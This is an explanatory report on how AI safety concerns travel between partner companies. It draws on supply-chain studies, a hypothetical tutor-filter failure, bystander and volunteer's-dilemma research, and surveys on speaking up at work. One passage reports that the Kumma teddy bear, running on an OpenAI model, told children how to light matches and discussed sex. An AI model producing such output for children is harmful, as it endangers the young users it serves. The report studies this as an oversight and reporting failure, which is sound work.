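# How Safety Concerns Are Reported and Acted On Across AI Company Partnerships

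## How a safety concern travels between partner companies

Companies that build and sell artificial intelligence rarely do all the work themselves. A developer trains the model, and a deployer puts it into a product or service. Other firms rent out computers, label training data, run tests or resell access. A person at one of these firms may notice a safety problem that only another firm can fix. An escalation channel is a defined route for getting such a concern to someone with the authority to act on it. Escalating a concern is harder between companies than within one.

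Such crossings are common. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and found links among about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after they dropped names that rarely appear. Many of these organisations hold several roles. A cloud provider, for example, may also train models and sell applications. The map does not include private deals.

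### An example, and a real case like it

Suppose a small company sells a homework tutor for ten-year-olds. The tutor runs on a large developer's model, which the company buys through a cloud provider. The developer's terms require anyone serving children to check ages and filter the model's output. While investigating slow responses, an engineer at the tutor company discovers that the filter has not run since an update six weeks ago. The developer assumes it is running. The engineer's manager wants to restore the filter eventually, but a contract with a school district starts on Monday.

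The company is invented, but such terms exist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells organisations serving minors to add safeguards such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring, because these organisations know best how their users will behave. Anthropic audits them periodically and may suspend those that fail to comply, but between audits it relies largely on what they report.

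A case similar to the example occurred in November 2025. PIRG, a US consumer group, tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy that used an OpenAI model. The bear explained how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex. After PIRG's warning, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). PIRG later tried signing up as a developer of such toys. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive vetting questions, and only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. An AI company that does not ask may not know that the product should have a children's filter.

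### Who can see, decide and fix

Most AI partnerships take one of five forms. Contracts vary, but the usual positions are these:

| Partnership | Who sees what | Who decides | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint development and release | Both firms see much of the model and its test results; each knows its own product best | Both, if each has a veto; otherwise the firm that releases | The developer for the model, the releasing firm for the product |
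| Cloud resale | The cloud provider holds the traffic; the developer may see none of it | The developer sets usage terms; the cloud provider controls access | The developer for the model; the customer for its product |
| Product built on another firm's model | The deployer sees its users and its own code; the developer sees, at most, calls to the model | The deployer, within the developer's terms | The deployer for filters and age checks; the developer for model behaviour |
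| Contracted labelling and testing | Workers see raw outputs and instructions, seldom what follows from their work | The developer | The developer |
| Outside evaluation | The evaluator sees what the access agreement allows | The developer, unless a regulator can step in | The developer |

Companies that develop a system together can set up a joint review board, with members from both firms, that must approve a release. They may then disagree about whether one partner went ahead without the board's approval, as in the dispute over Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

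When a cloud company resells a developer's model, which of them sees a problem first can change within months. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells other firms' models through its Bedrock service. AWS copies each model into accounts that its own staff run, and the developer has no access to the logs or to customers' prompts. What looks like an older version of AWS's abuse policy, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, offered developers anonymised statistics at most. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers who wanted its Claude Fable 5 model to send it their prompts and outputs, which would be stored for 30 days with human review. Anthropic noted that the rule also applied to customers with zero-retention terms at Google Cloud and Microsoft.

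By September there was a new plan, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems still scan for serious misuse, but the flags go to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. For other Fable customers, AWS now keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. Its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and it does not share the material with developers, though the details may differ by region. Anyone who designed an escalation channel in June around what Anthropic's reviewers could see would have had to redesign it by autumn. The scans look for things like cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. They would probably not flag a missing filter in a homework tutor, so only the engineer would know about it.

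When a product is built on another firm's model, neither company sees the whole system. Each company in the chain can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each can see only its own. Hiring software has the same problem. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe a résumé parser that shows no bias alone but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Vendors cannot see how employers use their tools, employers cannot inspect the algorithms, and auditors get limited access to systems and training data. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if everyone cooperated fully, no single party could see enough to audit the whole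 system. They rely on a literature review and legal analysis, so their paper is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how often it does.

The person who notices a problem may also have little power to fix it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) reproducing sensitive training data, which the developer can prevent more reliably in the model itself than downstream firms can with their own separate safeguards.

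Labellers and contract testers belong to the extended workforce, which includes contractors, vendor staff and temporary workers who do a company's work but are employed by another firm or by themselves. They may see a dangerous output before any of the developer's employees do, but they have the least say over what happens next. Outside evaluators have more standing. Anthropic says its evaluators include the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofit METR. Evaluators' findings can also concern firms that never hired them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image model that readily produces child sexual abuse imagery. The suppliers of its training data should then check their datasets, the makers of downstream applications should check their products, and other developers'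 models may share the flaw. The report calls for mechanisms to route findings to all of these parties.

### The steps of a report

For a concern to do any good, someone has to notice the problem, decide to speak, find a recipient, make the recipient understand, reach a person with authority, get action and hear back. Losses at each step compound. In a hypothetical case where a concern has an 80% chance of passing each step it reaches, about 21% of concerns would get through all seven. If the chance fell to 50% at three of the steps, about 5% would. A company boundary can therefore stop many concerns by making a few steps harder, even if it doesn't block any step completely.

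Problems are harder to notice when knowledge of the system is split between companies. The tutor engineer can see that the filter is off but does not know how the model behaves with children without it, while the developer's staff know more about the model but nothing about the filter. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this split more generally: users best understand their own use of a system but may not know of failure modes that people further up the chain have found. It is also unclear which company is responsible for a problem. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that let people in other industries isolate and correct a failure. If nobody can tell which part failed, each firm can sincerely believe that another is responsible.

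Then the engineer must decide whether to speak, probably with a confidentiality agreement in mind. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), a study of the chip industry, cites legal research which found that lead firms in AI value chains use trade secrecy terms and non-disclosure agreements to keep suppliers silent. Even when management has invited external reviewers in, employees might fear that talking to them would breach a contract, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Its suggested remedies include private interviews and a clear explanation from management of what the agreements cover. This is easy to do inside one firm, but when two are involved, both sets of lawyers have to agree on the explanation.

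Retaliation, meaning any harm done to a person because they reported, can also come from a partner company. The tutor company can promise not to punish the engineer, but it cannot make that promise for the developer, which could end the contract and with it the engineer's job, or for a client that asks it to take a particular contractor off a project. Whether the law helps depends on the jurisdiction and the person's employment status.

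Finding someone to report to may be the hardest step, because the engineer has no standing with the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75% for speak-up culture, the shared expectation about whether raising concerns is safe and useful. The supporting quotation describes Microsoft employees reporting through existing channels, with protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity, but does not mention the staff of customers or suppliers. Messages from a provider to its customer can also reach the wrong person. When AWS detects a possible violation, it emails the address on the customer's account, which at the tutor company could easily be the manager's.

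If the engineer does get a message to the other company, it may go through an account manager and a lawyer before anyone technical reads it. "The output filter has not run since the update" can arrive as "customer reports filtering issue". The logs and the reasoning are most easily lost at the handover, when a concern passes from one company to the other.

There are proposals for the familiar problem of reaching someone with authority. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests a team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board and can serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that management can capture such a team. The team would also have authority in only one company, so the developer's auditors could not order the tutor company to restore its filter. The developer's strongest option is suspension, which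 would shut down the whole product. An engineer who expects a suspension has a reason to keep quiet, and colleagues have a reason to hope the engineer does. If the two firms do settle the matter, they may do so confidentially and never tell the engineer the outcome.

There is little direct evidence on people who report across company lines. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly drew 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, from public lists of notable whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault. Half made their first report to an outside party, and over 80% made their last report to one. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The sample is skewed towards famous and successful cases, so we cannot tell from it whether partners' staff notice less, keep quiet more often or just rarely become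 famous.

### Misconduct and disagreement over risk

The tutor engineer has a fairly easy case to make, because the terms require a filter and the filter is off. Suppose instead that the filter is on, but the engineer thinks it is too weak for ten-year-olds. Then nobody has broken a rule, but the engineer and the manager disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and the developer may hold a third view.

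An investigator can establish what happened in a misconduct case, but a disagreement over risk has to go to people who have the technical knowledge to judge it, the power to delay a release and an obligation to give reasons. Staff on a hotline built for fraud reports are likely to close a disagreement over risk as "no violation found", which is accurate but doesn't help the person who called.

Many AI safety concerns are disagreements of this sort, since the rules are still unsettled. Schuett notes that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and that frontier AI risks are inherently difficult to assess. The law often does not cover such concerns. Bommasani and colleagues observe that many whistleblower protections focus on violations of law, while releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not break any law. They suggest that policymakers consider protecting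 good-faith reports of risk more broadly. Partner companies can also disagree about the same product even when each follows its own safety policy.

This limits how far older evidence applies. The most common kinds of wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%), and these cases usually involved a fact that someone could uncover.

### What counts as effective

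An effective channel is one that produces results a company can measure:

- hazards fixed: the share of real hazards reported that someone then removed or reduced
- time to action: the days from the first report to the first step that lowered the risk
- reporters unharmed: the share who suffered no retaliation, including lost contracts and quiet removal from projects
- repeat use: whether people who reported once, and colleagues who watched them do it, would use the channel again

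Partner companies have to measure response time across both firms. If the tutor company closes its ticket after three days by forwarding it, and the developer closes its own five days after opening it, both can record prompt work even if the message sat unread for a month in between. Companies also need to read time to action alongside the other measures, because a firm can shorten it by fixing only the easy problems.

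A count of reports is a poor substitute. If one company has 40 hazards and its staff report 10% of them, and another has 8 hazards and its staff report half, each receives four reports. A rise in the count may mean that the product got worse or that people began to trust the reporting channel, and a count of zero may mean that the company is safe or that its staff are afraid to report. The share of reports that are substantiated, meaning that an investigation found them at least partly correct, is useful for misconduct but much less so for disagreements over risk, where there may be no fact to confirm until somebody gets hurt.

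Good outcome data are scarce. Beri and Baker distinguish tips that affected the wrongdoing from those that did not, but they found only the first kind in public lists. In the 19 cases of ongoing wrongdoing with a known end, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. That includes the time before anyone discovered it, so it does not measure how quickly anyone acted.

### Whether the channel survives the partnership

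A reporting channel is durable if it keeps working through commercial pressure, a dispute, an acquisition or the end of the contract. People are most likely to need it at these times, when the two firms have the least reason to help.

Anthropic's data rule shows how commercial pressure can change a safety arrangement. The rule put off enterprise customers, The Stack reported. About three months later, those customers had negotiated a version they liked better, which kept the automated scanning but dropped the requirement for review by Anthropic's staff. It is hard to tell from outside whether the change reduced safety. Partners will probably press for similar changes to any reporting channel that loses them money or embarrasses them.

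Partnerships can also stop suddenly. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 became available on Bedrock, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users, citing a US export control directive, according to InfoQ. Kumma, by contrast, returned to sale after a suspension by its supplier. FoloToy had told PIRG that it was halting all sales for a safety audit, but The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) reported that by late November the bear was selling for US$99 with a chatbot from a platform owned by the Chinese firm ByteDance. Futurism found that customers could also choose two of OpenAI's newest models for it. Someone who had warned OpenAI about the bear in mid-November could not have been sure two weeks later whose model it used.

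In a dispute, lawyers tend to tell staff to stop talking to the other side, and after an acquisition, the buyer may inherit a file of complaints about itself. A reporting channel is more likely to survive these events if both firms keep the records and the contact is whoever holds a safety post, rather than a salesperson. Lawyers often write confidentiality clauses to outlast the contract. They would have to do the same for the duty to notify, which is the obligation to tell a partner about a hazard within a set time. Otherwise, when the contract ends, the engineer is still bound to silence and the developer no longer has to be told about hazards.

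## Theory and experiments on shared responsibility

In the homework tutor example, one engineer knew that the filter was off, but often several people know about a problem. A colleague may have read the same log, and someone on the developer's monitoring team may have noticed odd traffic. Each of them can leave the report to the others, so having more witnesses may not make a report more likely. Economists have a model of this problem, and both economists and psychologists have run many experiments on it.

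### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit everybody. Suppose N people have noticed the same hazard. If at least one of them reports it, someone fixes it and all N people gain b. Anyone who reports bears a burden c, which may be an hour of work, an awkward meeting or a damaged career. Because c is smaller than b, a person who was sure that nobody else would report the hazard would do so, but if they were sure that somebody else would, they would rather keep quiet and gain b without bearing c.

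One solution is for a particular person to report while the rest stay silent, but the group then needs some way of settling who that person is. If its members cannot talk and nothing sets them apart, the natural equilibrium is one in which they all behave alike and each stays silent with the same probability, q. People will only leave the choice to chance if both options pay equally well:

- Reporting pays b − c for certain.
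- Silence pays b unless the other N − 1 people are silent too, so on average it pays b × (1 − q^(N−1)).

Setting these equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, so each person stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The probability that nobody reports is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)), whereas a lone observer always reports.

| Observers | Each stays silent, c/b = 0.2 | Nobody reports, c/b = 0.2 | Nobody reports, c/b = 0.5 |
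|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 46% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% | 50% |

When the burden of reporting (c) is a fifth of the benefit (b), two observers leave the hazard unreported 4% of the time, and ten leave it unreported about 17% of the time. Adding more observers never raises this above 20%, the value of c/b. Raising c/b to 0.5 has a larger effect, increasing the chance that neither of two observers reports from 4% to 25%.

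The equilibrium also leaves each person with b − c on average, the same as they would have had by reporting, so they gain nothing by hoping that someone else will act. Diekmann found a definite recommendation for rational players only when they can communicate freely.

*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that the chance that nobody acts still rises with the number of players, even if the group first collects the names of everyone willing to come forward and then has only one of them do so.

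### Observers in two firms

The formula makes strong assumptions. It assumes that a single report is enough, and that everyone knows the hazard is real and how many others have seen it. It also assumes that they all have the same potential gains and losses, decide once and at the same moment, and care only about their own payoff.

Splitting the observers between two firms that cannot see each other's reports does not by itself change the formula, because players in the basic game never see each other's choices. The split matters once we relax the other assumptions.

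Colleagues in the same firm can talk to each other. *Multiple teams and the volunteer's dilemma* (Konrad, 2025) studies teams whose members can coordinate with each other but not with other teams. If coordination costs nothing, the players' total payoff depends only on the number of teams. Suppose two firms each have five observers who act in their joint interest, with c/b at 0.2. Each firm then behaves like a single player with five times as much to gain. It stays silent 4% of the time, and both firms are silent about 0.2% of the time, compared with 17% for ten people deciding alone. These figures are optimistic, since people who fear retaliation may not even tell their colleagues what they have seen. Still, the result suggests that a worried engineer's first useful step is to talk to a colleague.

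Mistaken beliefs about the other firm can do more damage. Suppose only two people know about the hazard, one in each firm, but each thinks ten people know. Each stays silent 84% of the time, the rate the formula gives for ten people, so nobody reports about 70% of the time. If they had known they were the only two, the chance of nobody reporting would have been 4%. *Let George Do It* describes the everyday version, in which a hazard goes unreported because everybody believes someone else will call. Partner firms can easily make this mistake. The tutor engineer may assume that a large developer with a monitoring team must have noticed, while the developer's staff assume that the customer is watching its own filter.

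Reports can also get lost in the handover between companies. Suppose ten people at the tutor company know about a flaw that only the developer can fix, and each report has an independent 50% chance of reaching the developer. This halves the expected benefit to anyone who reports, so fewer people do, and some of their reports get lost. The chance that no report arrives rises from 17% to about 36%. If a report had less than a 20% chance of getting through, even a lone observer would keep quiet, because the expected benefit would not outweigh the drawbacks of reporting.

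### The classic bystander experiments

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms, then played them a recording of another student apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought one other person could hear it, and to 31% among those who thought four others could. This tendency to help less when others could help too is called the bystander effect.

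The other listeners were recordings, but if they had been real people acting independently at these rates, the victim's chance of getting help would have been 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. That chance would have stayed almost the same even though each person was much less likely to help when they believed more people were listening.

Groups did much worse in another of the pair's experiments, in which smoke came through a vent while students filled in questionnaires. Three quarters of students who were alone reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups. These students could see each other, and the smoke might have been harmless, so each could take the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the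 Bystander Effect*, lists two other standard explanations: evaluation apprehension, the fear of looking foolish over a false alarm, and diffusion of responsibility, feeling less responsible because others are present.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 7,700 participants, confirmed the bystander effect, in which individuals are less likely to help when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

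A missing filter, like the seizure, is clearly a problem to anyone who sees it. A disagreement over risk is more ambiguous, like the smoke. A contract tester who gets a disturbing answer from a model, then sees the developer release the model on schedule, may reasonably conclude that someone more senior has looked into it. The tester has no easy way to check.

### When more observers help

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that in larger groups, each member is less likely to act and it is more likely that nobody acts. Experiments usually support the first prediction but not the second, according to the literature review in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025).

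Campos-Mercade's experiment shows why. Eighty participants in Copenhagen each played either a bystander or a victim. The victim started a round with 20 points and lost one every second until one of the bystanders paid 4 points to stop the loss. Everyone knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so pluralistic ignorance could not play a part. Participants played in groups with one, two or four bystanders:

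| Bystanders | Each helps at once | Each never helps | Victim gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 28.6% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 35.3% | 98.2% |

Bystanders in larger groups mostly delayed helping in the hope that someone else would step in, and a few more of them never helped. Victims still did better in larger groups, and their average wait fell from 5.6 seconds with one bystander to 3.2 with four, although the differences in waiting time were not statistically significant. The pattern was similar when participants played against a running clock instead of choosing a waiting time in advance.

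The explanation is that about 30% of the bystanders never helped, whatever the size of the group, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people. Other experiments had similar results. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer. In *Revisiting the Bystander Effect* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2017), people gave money less often when others could give too, but the recipient still ended up better off.

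Theorists have since revised the model. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) lets players differ in their costs. The chance of success may then rise or fall as the group grows, but the average player always does better. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the cost of volunteering falls sharply when several people do it, and finds that larger groups may then be more likely to succeed if the cost is low enough. Whistleblowing is one of the paper's examples, because it is harder to retaliate against many people than against one. With c/b at 0.2, its formula gives a chance of total silence of about 0.2% for two observers and 0.1% for ten. But the formula assumes that a second reporter cuts the cost to each by 80%, which seems generous, since an employer can dismiss two contractors almost as easily as one.

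Campos-Mercade's explanation works only if the people who never help are scattered roughly at random. If 30% of people never help, the chance that a random group of four contains only such people is under 1%. But people in a company often have the same reasons for silence. Ten contractors who have signed the same confidentiality agreement and depend on the same client may all keep quiet, in which case ten witnesses are hardly more likely to produce a report than one. A witness with a different employer and contract may raise the chance of a report more than an eleventh contractor would. This is probably the best argument for letting the staff of both partners report to the same place.

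*Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) reports the most relevant recent test. The researchers hired workers on Clickworker, an online labour market that offers AI-style labelling work, to rate user comments for hate speech. Each worker rated 30 comments alone for €0.90. The researchers then asked for a volunteer to rate 30 more, and promised everyone in the team another €0.90 if at least one person did. Of the 2,142 workers who finished, 51% to 55% volunteered, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. About 93% correctly remembered their team's size, so they had not simply overlooked it. At these rates, a team of three would lack a volunteer about one time in ten, and a team of 30 almost never.

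Two further findings qualify this. When the researchers told workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the money, volunteering did depend on team size. Workers were also more willing to volunteer when they thought a teammate was likely to, which is the opposite of what the volunteer's dilemma predicts. A labeller who believes that safety reports matter, and that colleagues make them, may behave more like these workers than like the players in the model. Still, the workers only had to volunteer for extra work, which annoys no one, and not to tell a client that its product was dangerous.

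### Open secrets at work

Employees are less willing to raise a problem when they know their colleagues are also aware of it. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found this in three studies, reported in *The voice bystander effect*. The first compared employees within teams at a Fortune 500 company (132 employees and their managers), the second put 163 undergraduates into a hierarchy in a laboratory, and the third gave 440 US workers a written scenario. The sample sizes come from Maryland Smith (2019), the business school where some of the research took place. The result held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. Psychological safety alone may therefore not be enough to get a widely known problem reported.

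Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect should be strongest when an employee's peers get on well with managers, because those peers could easily raise the matter themselves. This is a problem for partnerships, which usually rely on a few people with good contacts on the other side. If the tutor company's account manager speaks to the developer every Thursday, the engineer has a good excuse to say nothing.

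Informal discussion can make diffusion of responsibility worse. In Maryland Smith's *Rumors, Open Secrets and Tesla's Blind Spot*, two of the researchers warn that online rumour mills may hinder reform, because each person feels less obliged to step forward once a problem is common knowledge. An internal chat channel full of complaints about a model could have the same effect if nobody responsible for safety reads it.

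The first study is correlational, so it cannot rule out that open secrets differ from other problems in some additional way. These results concern how willing each individual was to speak, not whether management was less likely to hear about problems that many people knew of. Campos-Mercade's results for victims show that the two can differ widely.

### Rewards, retaliation and hotlines

People are less inclined to leave reporting to others when they stand to gain from reporting. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) tested this with a bargaining game in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*. One player proposed how to divide a pot of money, and only that player and some of the others, the insiders, knew how much it held. When the pot was small, outsiders might reject a modest offer as unfair, so insiders had a financial reason to reveal the pot's size. When it was large, they had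 only altruistic reasons. An earlier version of the paper reports that insiders who expected to gain did not leave reporting to others, even though they could have gained more by doing so. When their motives were purely altruistic, the presence of other insiders made them much less likely to report.

Most AI safety concerns are closer to the large pot. The tutor engineer gains little from restoring the filter, because the benefit goes mainly to children who will never hear about it. This evidence suggests that the engineer will leave it to someone else.

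Retaliation is harder to study in experiments because an experimenter can charge participants for speaking up but cannot end their careers. In an experiment with groups of three to about 100 people, a higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. The Clickworker volunteers also gave little weight to differences in cost. These results seem to contradict the model, in which cost matters more than group size. But the costs were small sums or a few minutes of work, so the results are weak evidence of how someone who might lose a job or a visa would act.

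Experiments on who should run a hotline have given conflicting results. In one published in 2015, lower-tier employees said they would be more likely to report through a channel run by an outside firm than one run by their own company. The outside channel also weakened the discouraging effect of other bystanders. A similar experiment from 2009 did not find an advantage for outside channels. A hotline run by a third party would suit partner firms because neither would control it, but what employees say they would do is weak grounds for choosing it.

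### What people predict and what they do

Psychologists at VU University in Amsterdam tested how readily students would report an unethical study. A stern experimenter told 149 students about an earlier sensory deprivation study in which participants had panicked and hallucinated, and researchers had ignored two people who asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat it with students, and asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the harm. He then left the participant in a room with a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a research committee.

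The psychologists described the same situation in detail to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| | Would do so, by their own prediction | Thought the average student would | Actually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message and not report | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report to the committee | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

About seven times as many students predicted they would report as actually did. Of the 14 who reported, nine wrote the message before reporting. Students who reported did not differ significantly from the others on any of six personality traits, so a company could hardly have picked them out in advance.

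The students in the experiment had almost nothing to fear, because the forms were anonymous and the experimenter had no power over their careers. Most still went along with him, which suggests that removing the risk of retaliation would not by itself get people to speak up. An anonymous hotline, much like the mailbox in the experiment, helps people who have already decided that something is wrong and that it is their business to report it.

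People also seem to misjudge their reasons for reporting. James Dungan, Liane Young and Adam Waytz polled 150 people from many professions. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that these people were consistently poor at predicting how much concern for others and loyalty mattered to whistleblowing, and that they expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to. If so, asking staff which reporting channel they would use may identify features that seem important to them but have little effect on whether they report.

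### From students to engineers

How far these findings apply to an engineer at an AI company is uncertain. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) points out that many studies of whistleblowing survey students or the employees of one or a few companies, which makes it hard to know whether a measure works in other organisations. The Amsterdam students had about ten minutes to think, with an authority figure nearby. An engineer may have weeks, can check the logs and can ask a colleague, all of which should make reporting more likely. But an engineer could also lose a salary, a reference and perhaps a work permit, and more than half of the well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation.

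The laboratory percentages are therefore poor grounds for predicting that 9% of engineers will report, or that 98% of hazards known to four people will reach management. It is safer to infer that individuals are reluctant to act when others could, because this appears among students, working adults and employees at a large company, although the Clickworker result shows that it is not universal. The gap between intention and action probably also exists outside the laboratory, though its size may differ.

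Whether extra observers help in a real partnership depends mostly on whether at least one of them is willing to report despite the personal consequences. If everyone would lose more by reporting (c) than they would gain from the hazard being reported (b), the situation is no longer a volunteer's dilemma and nobody reports, however many people know. That could easily be true of contractors whose client can end their contracts. If even a few people have secure jobs or strong convictions, more observers should usually help, provided that the hazard is recognisable and nobody takes the others' silence as reassurance.

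Two partner firms could test how their staff report problems by planting a harmless but recognisable fault where employees of both can see it. They would tell only a few people in advance, then record who reports the fault, to whom, and how long the report takes to reach someone who can fix it. The results would be more useful than another survey of what people think they would do. Banks and software companies already send their own employees fake phishing emails for much the same reason.

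## Surveys of speaking up at work

Unlike laboratory experiments, surveys let researchers ask about concerns that people had in real jobs, sometimes over many years. But the results depend on who chooses to answer, and on whether they remember what they did and are willing to admit it.

### Psychological safety

Much of this research uses a scale that Amy Edmondson, a management professor at Harvard, developed in the 1990s. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. A close-knit team may lack it, since members may suppress disagreement to keep the peace.

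Edmondson studied teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 staff. She interviewed employees and sat in on meetings, then surveyed 53 teams, and 427 people from 51 of them replied. Two or three managers from outside each team rated how well it learned and performed. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in learning behaviour, such as asking questions and admitting errors, when team members rated their own behaviour, and 35% when the outside managers rated it. People who are content with their team may rate it highly on everything, so 35% is probably the better guide.

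That is still a strong relationship, but it does not show which came first. A team that stained furniture at the factory used to respond to criticism by looking for a fault to hold against the critic. Later, its members thanked people who pointed out drips. A team that has a few such experiences will probably come to feel safer, so speaking up may produce psychological safety as well as result from it. Edmondson surveyed one company at one point in time, so she did not claim to have shown causation.

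Scores varied a good deal within the company. Three publications teams with the same design and resources scored 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the lowest-scoring team said its leader did not want to know when things went badly. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson says psychological safety typically belongs to a group of four to 20 people rather than a whole organisation. A good company-wide average can therefore hide a team whose members are afraid to speak. It is also a poor guide to partnerships. The tutor engineer may be comfortable telling close colleagues about the missing filter but not know how the developer's staff would react to a call.

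### Better teams with more errors

Edmondson had earlier studied medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting the better-led units to make fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts that the detected error rate was higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more favourably. Edmondson proposed that this was because nurses in these units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then visited the units. Those that seemed most open about mistakes tended to have the most detected errors.

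CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* (2003) illustrates this with a patient's choice between a unit that reports one drug error in every 500 patient days and one that reports ten times as many. The second may well be safer. With only eight units, though, differences between their patients or some unlucky months could also have affected the result.

Companies can easily mistake honest reporting for poor work when they compare suppliers. If a developer ranks its labelling firms by the number of faults they report in their own work, or deducts money for each fault, the firm with the most honest staff may lose the contract.

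Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching people work. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) drew on direct observation of hospital staff and found that nurses mostly worked around the problems they met, without telling anyone who could remove the cause. Similarly, if the tutor engineer restarts the filter by hand every morning, the children are protected, but the developer doesn't find out about the fault, and the filter fails again when the engineer goes on holiday.

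### What people keep to themselves

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about staying silent at work for a study published in 2003. 85% of the employees recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The issues ranged from ethical problems to ordinary matters such as a colleague's incompetence or a badly run process. When asked why they had kept quiet, 30% said they feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, 28% feared damaging a relationship, 25% felt that speaking up would be pointless, and 23% feared punishment. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but the reasons are useful to know because a policy against retaliation directly addresses only the fear of punishment.

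People may also keep quiet under a manager who would have listened. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Edmondson started from interviews with 190 employees of a multinational company and identified five unspoken rules that people bring to work with them:

- don't criticise something the boss may feel attached to
- don't speak without solid data or a solution
- don't go over the boss's head
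- don't embarrass the boss in public
- expect your career to suffer if you speak up

In later surveys, people who believed these rules more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other explanations such as the manager's behaviour. A new manager's staff may therefore stay silent even if the manager has done nothing to cause it.

Contacting a partner firm can break several of the rules at once, because it bypasses the boss and embarrasses them in front of a customer or supplier. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, interviewed a consultant who did this. The client wanted software that rounded property coordinates, which could have wrongly denied some owners insurance. The consultant suggested marking borderline cases for another check, but the client refused to discuss it. The consultant's manager reprimanded them for speaking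 out of turn and threatened to fire them, and the consultant resigned.

### Fear and futility

Morrison later reviewed the research on employee voice, management scholars' term for speaking up, in 2011, 2014 and 2023. The 2011 review describes two judgements people make before they speak, whether it is safe and whether it will do any good. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, someone who is afraid thinks the burden of reporting (c) is large, while someone who finds reporting futile expects it to bring little or none of the benefit (b). Either belief can keep a person quiet, so a company cannot tell from silence alone which one it has to deal with.

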